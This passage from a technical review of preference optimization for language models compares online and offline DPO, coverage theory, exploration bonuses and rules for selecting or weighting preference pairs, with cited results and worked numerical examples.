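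Data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), a method from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a larger bonus to pairs unlike those the judge has already seen. It describes a pair by the difference ψ between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The bonus is proportional to

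$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. If λ is 1 and ψ has length 1, the square root is 1 for a kind of difference the judge has never seen and 0.1 after 99 comparisons of exactly that kind.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows roughly with √T, assuming that the true reward is a linear function of these representations. The bound also contains a factor exponential in the size of the reward function's coefficients. The version they tested estimates the bonus size from recent comparisons instead of using the one the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. The active DPO method in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) also loses its theoretical guarantee when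 it selects pairs by the reward's confidence interval.

After three rounds with Llama-3-8B, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO without a bonus. On easy programming problems, where tests determined which program was better, a Qwen model solved 62.5% after training with DEPO and 57.6% after training with DPO. DEPO's average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, but −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original reference model. This fits Li and Yan's warning about comparing new responses with a weak reference.

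## Why training on a model's own responses helps

Whether developers can repair fixed or stale data depends on what is wrong with it. If a fixed dataset lacks good responses, developers can add some. If its labels are poor, they can relabel it once with a reward model. But if a pair is useful only while it resembles what the policy currently writes, no dataset stays useful for long, and developers have to keep generating new responses.

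Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for why their online method outperformed their offline one at equal KL divergence. Other researchers have since developed two theories. One concerns coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those a better policy would give. The other starts from the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one.

### Replaying an online run in random order

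A policy changes during online training, so it produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues tested whether this explains the online advantage in the shuffling experiment described in the section on stale responses. They trained a new copy of the SFT model, in random order, on about 128,000 pairs saved from the online run with the preference model's labels. The new copy therefore had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy.

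On summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, the shuffled pairs worked little better than the original offline dataset. The order of the pairs therefore matters, and a wider range of responses can't explain the gap by itself.

The Chatbot Arena data were an exception, with training on the shuffled pairs coming close to matching online training. A developer would still have to generate just as many responses, because the shuffled dataset exists only after a complete online run.

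### Training on a strong policy's responses

Shuffling also moves some of the poor responses from the start of the run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether better responses would help. They sampled two responses per prompt from the final policy of the online run and had the 11-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judgement label the pairs. Policies trained offline on these pairs for up to 20,000 updates were only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that generated the responses.

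This result contradicts the theoretical prediction that offline IPO, ignoring the KL penalty, should improve on the policy that generated the data. The derivation assumes that the data policy gives every possible response some probability. In practice, a strong policy puts most of its probability on a small share of them, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why the prediction fails.

Another possible reason is that the DPO and IPO losses use only the difference between two responses. If both responses come from a strong policy, the pair shows which one is better, but not that both are better than what the SFT model writes.

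Tang and colleagues then tried pairs with a larger difference in quality, taking one response from the online policy after 800 updates and the other after 4,000. These pairs worked no better, but replacing the later policy's response with one from the SFT model helped considerably. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and its responses were close to the SFT model's because that model had trained on all of them. They conclude that closeness to the starting policy matters more than the quality of the responses or the difference between them. Pairs close to the starting policy allow at least one solid improvement on it, much like the beginning of an online run.

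This limits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Better chosen responses may help only if the policy could plausibly generate them itself. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu on preference pairs from much stronger models made it worse.

### Ranking responses and writing them

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also rank responses, since its implicit reward gives each one a score. Offline policies might do worse because they rank responses less accurately than the preference model that guides online training. Tang and colleagues found that the preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also better at ranking responses from the online run, though their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

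But the online policies generated better responses than the offline ones, even though they ranked slightly less than half of the stored pairs correctly, about as well as guessing. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. No policy, online or offline, could rank its own responses reliably better than chance.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split between ranking responses and writing them on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As offline DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, the policy ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but its win rate peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward model, both the reward score and the win rate rose throughout the range tested.

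At low KL divergence, however, offline DPO had the higher win rate. He and colleagues suggest that DPO benefited from learning directly from human labels, whereas GRPO relied on a reward model that approximated them imperfectly. Tang and colleagues did not find this advantage, perhaps because their simulated preferences were easier for a preference model to learn. Stored human labels may therefore be most useful early in training, before the policy has moved far from the data.

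The probabilities of the stored responses suggest how a policy can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them. In all of Tang and colleagues' runs, the chosen responses in the original dataset became less probable, most sharply in offline training. The offline policies widened the margin between chosen and rejected responses largely by making the rejected ones even less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data at all and would then be judged only if they were sampled online.

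### A simpler loss and larger policies

If this side effect of contrasting two responses caused the whole gap between online and offline training, a loss without the contrast should remove it. Tang and colleagues tested best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, where offline training was about as good, and slightly better at high KL divergence. They suggest that imitating the chosen response may be enough for data of this kind.

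With best-of-2, training on the shuffled pairs also matched online training closely. The order of the pairs mattered much less, and the range of responses could explain most of the remaining gap. So the reason for the online advantage seems to depend on the loss.

Larger policies gave a similar result. Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters and kept the same preference model. On two of the three tasks, this closed much of the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs. The gap between online training and training on the original offline data narrowed only slowly as the policy grew. A large policy may be able to learn from useful responses in almost any order, but the dataset still has to contain them.

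### Measuring coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the online advantage through coverage. Let μ be the policy that wrote the training responses and π a policy that a developer might want to reach. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities for any response:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

If π gives a response 20% of the time and μ gives it 0.1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 200. A high coefficient means poor coverage, because the data contain few examples of a response that π gives often.

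Song and colleagues compare two conditions, both for data sampled from the reference model. Global coverage requires a limit on the coefficient for every possible policy. Local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while RLHF with online sampling needs only local coverage. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the training distribution, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

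$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for RLHF}$$

The local coefficient is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. The difference between RLHF and DPO comes from the KL penalty, which RLHF computes on the policy's own responses and DPO applies only through the stored ones. Neither method gets extra judgements, since both learn their rewards from the same fixed pairs.

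### A response the data never contain

An example with three possible responses shows the difference. The reference model produces y₁ and y₂ about half the time each, and the bad response y₃ once in a million. A dataset of 10,000 pairs sampled from this model would almost certainly not contain y₃. Suppose β is 0.1 and the best policy produces y₁ four times as often as y₂.

| Response | Reference model | Best policy | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
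|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 80% | 48.5% |
| y₂ | 50% | 20% | 12.1% |
| y₃ | 0.0001% | Almost 0% | 39.3% |

The last two policies have the same DPO loss because both give y₁ four times as often as y₂. The implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are each only 0.05 lower in the bad policy, yet 39% of its answers are y₃. Xu, Fu and colleagues' earlier example relied on a judge whose preference never varied, but Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when the judge's choices are noisy and the implicit rewards are almost exactly right for the responses in the data.

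RLHF would correct the bad policy quickly. About 39% of its samples would be y₃, and the KL penalty on each would be 0.1 × log(0.393/0.000001), or about 1.29, while the difference in reward between y₁ and y₂ is only 0.14. The policy could keep y₃ as common as y₁ only if the reward model mistakenly scored y₃ about 1.3 points higher than y₁. This is why the proof for RLHF assumes a limit on the reward model's scores.

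The KL penalty can still allow a rare response to become much more likely. In this example, a policy with a KL divergence of only 1 could give y₃ 9.5% of the time, 95,000 times as often as the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their guarantee is useful only if the local coefficient is reasonably small.

They also tested whether fresh responses help without new labels. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled fresh responses. The table compares DPO and HyPO on summarization with Pythia models and on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

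| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B model, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |

Online sampling therefore helps partly by preventing drift. But HyPO did worse than PPO on summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better to new responses.

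Moving probability to unseen responses can help. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Song and colleagues described each response by 16 numerical features that determined its reward, and left the best response out of the data. DPO still made that response more probable, even as it made the chosen responses in the data less probable, because the best response shared features that made other responses win. In another simulation, with no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. Language models do share features between responses, so covering useful features in the data may matter more than covering exact texts. Such extrapolation can also go too far, as when Geng and colleagues' model learned to write 81 headings from pairs of responses with two and three.

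### How coverage improves during training

Coverage changes during online training because each update changes the policy that generates the next responses, whereas the theory so far treats coverage as fixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a judge also labels each new batch.

They define coverage by how much the responses vary in the features that determine reward. With a single feature that a response either has or lacks, the coefficient is

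$$C = \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of responses with the feature under the policy that writes the data, and p* is the share under the target policy. Suppose p* is 50% and the starting policy's share is 1%. The coefficient is about 25, and only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs contain one response with the feature and one without it. If the first round of training raises the share to 20%, the coefficient drops to 1.6, and about 320 of the next 1,000 pairs show the contrast. An offline learner would still get only about 20 per 1,000.

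Kim and colleagues prove that once each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to the initial coverage coefficient, on-policy DPO converges exponentially. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor every round, until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To bring the error down to ε, the two methods need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

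labelled pairs, leaving out constants and smaller factors. C is now the worst coefficient for any policy within distance R of the target, and both R and ε measure distance in the policy's parameters. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest case, and it applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses.

The following numbers use C = 10,000 and R = 5.

| Target error ε | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
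|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

On-policy training has no advantage if a rough result is enough, but its advantage grows quickly as the target becomes stricter. Convergence is exponential in the number of rounds. The total number of pairs still eventually grows with 1/ε², but poor coverage no longer multiplies that term. Kim and colleagues suggest using more samples early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters most.

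The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the true preferences and that the policy's score for each response is linear in the response's features. Tang and colleagues' online method violates the first assumption because its labels come from an imperfect preference model, so the proof can't explain the gap they measured.

Both methods also need about C pairs before they can learn much, a problem that exploration bonuses are meant to solve. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe online preference optimization as mainly reshaping what the model already does.

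Kim and colleagues used reward models as judges in their own experiments. On summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the policy kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO, but when it was trained for five passes on the first round's pairs, it stopped improving after the first pass. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.4% after three on-policy rounds and 41.3% after three offline passes. The offline model scored slightly higher on three of the six other benchmarks.

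On summarization, the on-policy runs also had five times as many distinct response pairs as the offline run. A stricter test would give the offline run the same number of distinct pairs, all generated by the starting policy. If its win rate still levelled off, repeated pairs could not be the reason.

Kim and colleagues also show that fixed data can replace some of the policy's own responses. They calculate in advance a mixture of prompts and responses that covers all the features well, and combine it in equal parts with responses from the current policy. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on C. But the calculation has to consider every possible response to every prompt, which isn't feasible for a language model.

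### Judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training helps when a reward model adds no information to the preference pairs it learned from. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, however well the data covers the possible responses, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Song and colleagues reach a different result because they limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards.

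One explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the numbers in that sum also determine which token the policy writes next. A policy trained with DPO therefore has to learn the equivalent of every turn, even though the labels only compare finished responses.

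A reward model can learn a simple rule from far fewer pairs. Online training then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches all policies. Developers could in principle restrict offline training to the same policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do so without first learning a reward.

The researchers tested this on summarization with Pythia models. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model, learned from the same preference pairs and were usually the same size. The online and offline versions both used DPO with the same settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The online version scored 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference data.

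Further tests addressed other explanations:

- **More data.** Adding new prompts nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely raised the win rate, so the benefit did not come simply from having more pairs.
- **Better ranking.** The reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate of the three. The order was the same when each picked the best of many new responses.
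- **Reward model size.** A reward model much smaller than the policy picked responses almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

Swamy and colleagues then made judging a summary about as hard as writing one, which should remove the online advantage. When the policy wrote two-word summaries, an extra round of online DPO improved the offline model by about one point at most. In a second test, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To predict this score, a reward model must in effect know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the model in this test, although another pass of offline DPO did.

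These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't predict the human summary gives poor labels, which would make online training useless whichever explanation is correct.

Another of their experiments suggests that the reward model isn't enough by itself. They built a preference dataset entirely from the SFT model's responses, labelled by GPT-4o. One round of online DPO from the SFT model then did about as well as offline DPO. Both used responses from the same model, and the reward model's labels gave no clear advantage over GPT-4o's. An advantage appeared only when the policy trained with offline DPO generated new responses and the reward model labelled them.

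Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, uses no separate judge. It combines ordinary DPO on stored human preferences with training on fresh responses, which the policy scores using its own implicit reward. They report that it outperformed DPO, PPO and GRPO. If fresh responses help even without a separate judge, an easier-to-learn judge can't be the only reason they help.

### Coverage and the shuffling experiment

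The shuffling experiment seems to contradict the coverage theory because the shuffled pairs covered the final online policy well, yet offline training on them stayed well below the online result on three of the four datasets. If the last tenth of the online run came from policies very similar to the final one, the dataset would contain that policy's typical responses at least a tenth as often as the policy produces them, so the coverage coefficient would be at most about 10.

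The results don't contradict each other if the offline policy drifted to responses that the online run never produced. In Song and colleagues' proof, offline methods need data that covers every possible policy, not just the one a developer hopes to reach, and the shuffled pairs don't provide that coverage. The best-of-2 result fits this explanation, because the best-of-2 loss directly raises the probability of responses in the data, which leaves less room for drift. With that loss, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training.

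Drift may not be the whole explanation. The order of the training data may also matter, even if the dataset covers everything. Polished response pairs from late in the run may teach the SFT model little in its first hundred updates, and early pairs may teach just as little to a later policy. The coverage bounds don't account for order because they describe a policy that already fits the data well, not the training that produces it.

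The experiment also counts against the idea that the preference model explains online training's advantage. The shuffled pairs carried that model's labels, so offline training on them should have gained any benefit the labels provide.

Repeating the shuffling experiment with HyPO's penalty would separate the effect of drift from the effect of data order. Researchers would train one copy of the SFT model on the shuffled pairs with IPO alone, and another with IPO plus a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. If the penalty closed most of the gap to online training, drift would be the main cause of that gap. Developers could then keep a fixed set of labelled pairs and generate fresh responses only for the penalty, though generating them would still take compute.

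If the penalty made little difference, researchers could next test whether the most useful pairs change during training. They could stop an online run at several points and train copies of the policy on equal numbers of pairs from its earlier, current and later versions, using the same judge to label them all. If pairs from the current version helped most each time, developers would need to refresh the data regularly, as in semi-online tuning. Labelling each set again with the original judge would show how much the learned judge adds. If the learned judge's labels mattered more than which version of the policy wrote the responses, developers could generate responses from the starting model once, in parallel, and have a reward model label them.

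## Which response pairs teach the most

Researchers who select or weight response pairs disagree about which are worth training on. OPTune gives the most weight to pairs in which the reward model scores one response far above the other. DOTA targets pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label. Other methods avoid such pairs because the label may be wrong.

Three invented pairs show how much the ranking method matters. In pair A, the chosen response earns 4 more points of reward than the rejected one, and the policy already gives the chosen response a much higher probability. In pair B, the reward gap is only 0.3 points, and the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability. In pair C, the gap is 1.5 points, and the policy gives both responses the same probability. OPTune ranks the pairs A, C, B, and DOTA ranks them in the reverse order.

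### Weighting pairs by reward gap

Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one response won. Chen and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since a gap of 4 points and a gap of 0.3 produce the same label. Their weighted DPO loss multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wDPO}} = -\,\sigma(\beta_2\,\Delta r)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

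The reward model's scores don't change during an update, so the gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient multiplied by the same weight. If β₂ is 1, the weight equals the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response, which is 0.98 for A, 0.82 for C and 0.57 for B.

The gap is never negative, because the winner is the response the reward model scores higher. All weights therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and no pair can count more than twice as much as another. A very small β₂ brings every weight close to 0.5, and a very large one brings nearly all of them close to 1. In both cases, the loss approaches ordinary DPO multiplied by a constant. The effect of the weighting therefore depends on how β₂ compares with the typical gap, and Chen and colleagues don't state the value they used.

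Weighting also leaves the goal for each pair unchanged. Pair B still pushes the policy to widen its margin without limit, only more gently. A stronger alternative treats the weight p as the probability that the label is correct. Writing m for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the loss is then

$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Its gradient is proportional to p − σ(m), so it reaches zero when σ(m), computed from the policy's margin m, equals the judge's confidence p. At m = 0, this difference is 0.48 for A and 0.07 for B, a ratio of 6.5. Under weighted DPO, the ratio of the gradients is only 1.7.

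Chen and colleagues compared weighted and plain DPO on the LIMA prompts, with the same training settings and the same shares of regenerated prompts. They report that weighted DPO performed significantly better and reached a given win score sooner. They show the gain only in a chart, without giving the numbers, and they ran AlpacaEval only on models trained with the weighted loss.

### Preference perplexity

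A large reward gap doesn't show whether the policy still has anything to learn from a pair. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to gap-based rules and measure the policy's own error instead. Their preference perplexity is

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi(y^-|x) - \log \pi(y^+|x)$$

A nat is a difference of one in natural log probability. Suppose the policy assigns A's chosen response a log probability 6 nats higher than its rejected one, making it about 400 times as probable, and assigns B's rejected response a log probability 5 nats higher than its chosen one. The preference perplexities, in nats, are then −6 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C.

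Zhang and colleagues justify the measure by rewriting the DPO gradient:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\nabla \text{PFP} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla \text{PFP}$$

The approximation is reasonable because DOTA refreshes the reference model when the two log-ratios in any pair differ by more than a set limit. With β at 0.1 and the paper's preferred setting, that limit is about 3.2, which keeps the σ factor between 0.42 and 0.58.

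They then conclude that a pair with a higher preference perplexity has a larger gradient, which doesn't follow. The gradient depends on how quickly preference perplexity changes with the parameters, and it can change quickly whether it is high or low. If the labels in pair B are swapped, its preference perplexity falls from 5 to −5, but the approximate gradient only reverses direction and keeps the same length. DOTA would still rank the two versions at opposite ends of the list.

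Preference perplexity would rank the pairs correctly if the loss had no reference model. Removing the reference from DPO changes each pair's weight to σ(β × PFP), which at β = 0.1 is 0.35 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.62 for B. The measure identifies pairs on which the policy's raw probabilities conflict with the judge's choice, and these may well be useful, but the gradient argument doesn't prove that they are.

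Response length also affects the score, because the log-probabilities are summed over all the tokens. Suppose the average negative log-probability is 0.5 nats per token in both responses, and the chosen response has 300 tokens while the rejected one has 200. The preference perplexity is 50, ten times pair B's, even though the per-token average is the same for both responses. With the lengths reversed, it is −50. The rule therefore tends to select pairs in which the judge chose the longer response, which could train the policy to write longer responses. Zhang and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that people's preferences apply to whole responses and that averaging over tokens would weaken the signal. DOTA averages the scores within each cluster of prompts, which partly cancels chance differences in length but not the effect of a judge's consistent preference for longer answers.

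### Margins in the policy's own rewards

A third kind of rule uses the implicit reward margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, without the factor β. The margin equals the preference perplexity under the reference model minus the preference perplexity under the policy. It measures how far training has moved the policy toward the chosen response, regardless of which response is now more probable under the policy. The table adds invented reference-model values for the three pairs.

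| Pair | Reward gap | OPTune's weight | Preference perplexity, policy | Preference perplexity, reference | Implicit margin | Weight in the plain DPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.98 | −6 | −5 | +1 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.57 | 5 | 8 | +3 | 0.43 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.52 |

Training has already moved the policy a long way toward the chosen response on pair B, but the policy still favors the rejected one. B therefore has the largest implicit margin and the smallest weight in the DPO gradient, while DOTA ranks it as the most valuable of the three pairs.

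*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pairs with the largest implicit margins. DPO treats every label as certain, and neural networks tend to learn clear patterns first and memorize noise later. If a pair's margin is still small after a round of training, its label may be wrong or reflect something incidental, such as length. From the second round on, SeRA keeps the top 70% of the stored pairs and adds pairs that the policy generated and scored itself. A policy that scores its own data can reinforce its mistakes, so in the third round SeRA averages the margins from two successive rounds.

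Compared with iterative DPO, selection without self-written pairs raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 63.0% to 65.4% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 59.6% to 61.0% on summaries. When the researchers included self-written pairs, the 1.1B model's win rate against its SFT version on general instructions rose from 64.5% to 74.2%, but Mistral-7B's fell from 89.0% to 86.9%. Selection outperformed iterative DPO on Mistral-7B only when the researchers added far more self-written pairs.

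SeRA can use the sign of the margin because its pairs already have labels. The active rule that Oh and colleagues tested picks pairs before they are labeled, so it uses the absolute margin. If the policy strongly favors the rejected response in a pair, the active rule would rank that pair near the top, and SeRA would discard it.

### Why large margins might help

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for preferring large margins. Label errors pull a model's estimated rewards toward zero, because contradictory labels partly cancel. An error is less likely to reverse the label of a pair with a large gap. If the measured gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing else is known about the true gap, the label is wrong about 38% of the time for pair B, 7% for C and almost never for A. Selecting large gaps also inflates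 the estimated rewards, which offsets the pull toward zero.

The reward model's gaps and the implicit margins correlate only weakly, so Deng and colleagues combine them. They convert each margin into a rough probability pᵢ that the label is correct, then calculate

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a pair needs a high probability from both sources to rank highly. The implicit margins come from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, so the preparation takes little compute.

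They tested each rule by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 stored pairs. The margins can be negative here because other judges labeled the pairs, and the reward model sometimes gives a higher score to the response they rejected. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
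| Reward gap, largest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gap, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward gap, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

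Neither margin was reliable for selecting pairs on its own. Training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins led to worse summaries than training on random pairs, and choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps gave no benefit on helpfulness and harmlessness. Combining the two margins worked well on all three tasks. Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are small for tests of 400 prompts.

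These results count against *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which favors pairs with small implicit margins because they produce stronger gradients. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient does shrink as its margin grows, but by that reasoning the most negative margins would be better still, and they produced some of the worst models. A strong gradient can therefore move the policy in the wrong direction. Deng and colleagues found that the policy fitted the pairs with the most negative margins about as quickly as those with large positive margins.

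### Comparing the rules on fresh responses

Zhang and colleagues tested several rules for selecting response pairs in online DPO, using prompts from HH-RLHF. For each selection rule in the table, the policy generated pairs for every prompt and then trained on the best 30%. This setup separates the choice of pairs from DOTA's method of choosing prompts. The scores are averages over four open-ended tests.

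| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 57.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Largest implicit margins, from Ko and colleagues | 58.3 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Combined margins, from Deng and colleagues | 60.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Highest preference perplexity | 61.8 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| All pairs | 62.0 | 72.7 | 73.7 |

Preference perplexity did best of the selection rules on all three models, despite the flaw in its derivation. Its average lead over combined margins was 1.8 points, and 1.9 when Zhang and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, although a less accurate reward model should make it riskier to train on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. They also compared the measure with the exact DPO loss but left the detailed results to a separate report. One drawback of the exact loss is that it is the same for every pair at the start of a round, when the policy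 equals the reference model.

The type of data may explain why such different rules succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the policy wrote both responses and a strong reward model labelled them, so a pair that the policy ranked wrongly often shows a mistake it can correct. In a stored dataset, a disagreement between the policy and the label is more likely to come from a bad label or a response beyond the policy's ability. But this can't be the whole explanation, because choosing pairs with large margins also helped in Deng and colleagues' online test. Over three rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on 5,000 of every 20,000 fresh pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 44.5% to 48.5%.

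### Very hard pairs and wrong labels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that the hardest pairs in a stored dataset can do more harm than good. A pair is hard if models trained on other pairs rank it wrongly or with little confidence. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the results.

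Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to hard, gave Mistral-7B a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 24.9% and 18.2%. Shuffling the easy half worked about as well as sorting it, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs. The method saves no computing overall, because it requires training six extra models on half the data each, which takes as much computing as three full runs.

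Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen models, the optimal share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that a pair's value depends on the model and the training setup as well as on the data.

They also tested whether wrong labels caused the problem by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, and if the labels were random, reversing them would leave them just as random. They also ran the test on a small dataset known for its high quality, whereas hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback,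 which has known labelling errors.

A more selective correction on UltraFeedback gives better evidence for their view. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than dropping the hard half did. But some pairs may have no correct label to restore. *PLC-DPO* (2026) distinguishes pairs with reversed labels from pairs that contain no information about preference, and argues that the second kind shouldn't move the policy toward either response.

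*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping close pairs if training handles them properly, but acknowledges that they are more likely to have wrong labels. A wrong label also does more damage on a pair that the policy ranks correctly, because DPO gives extra weight to pairs whose labels contradict the implicit rewards. Selecting pairs for disagreement makes this problem worse. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a method called PerpCorrect, which uses the difference in perplexity between a pair's two responses to find and correct wrong labels. DOTA, by contrast, treats a closely related signal as a sign that the pair is valuable.

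Tests with artificial label errors give some support to margin-based selection. When Ko and colleagues randomly swapped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, SeRA's lead over DPO grew. But real judges make systematic errors, which are harder to handle. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) swapped labels according to response length, to imitate a judge that prefers short answers. Once 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, ranked responses less accurately than plain DPO.

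### Correcting for where responses came from

OPTune multiplies each pair's loss by a measure of the pair's usefulness, so it trains the policy as if clear-cut pairs were more common than they are. This changes the objective even when every response is fresh. Weights can also correct for stored responses having come from a different model, and these importance weights are meant to recover the objective that fresh responses would have given. The correct weight for a pair is the product of its two responses' importance weights. Each is π/μ, the response's probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under μ, the model that wrote it.

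Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction of this kind called weighted preference optimization (WPO). They imagine sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping only those already in the stored dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to π(y⁺|x) × π(y⁻|x), so WPO multiplies each pair's loss by that product. WPO treats this weight as a constant during training so that the policy can't reduce the loss just by making the responses less probable.

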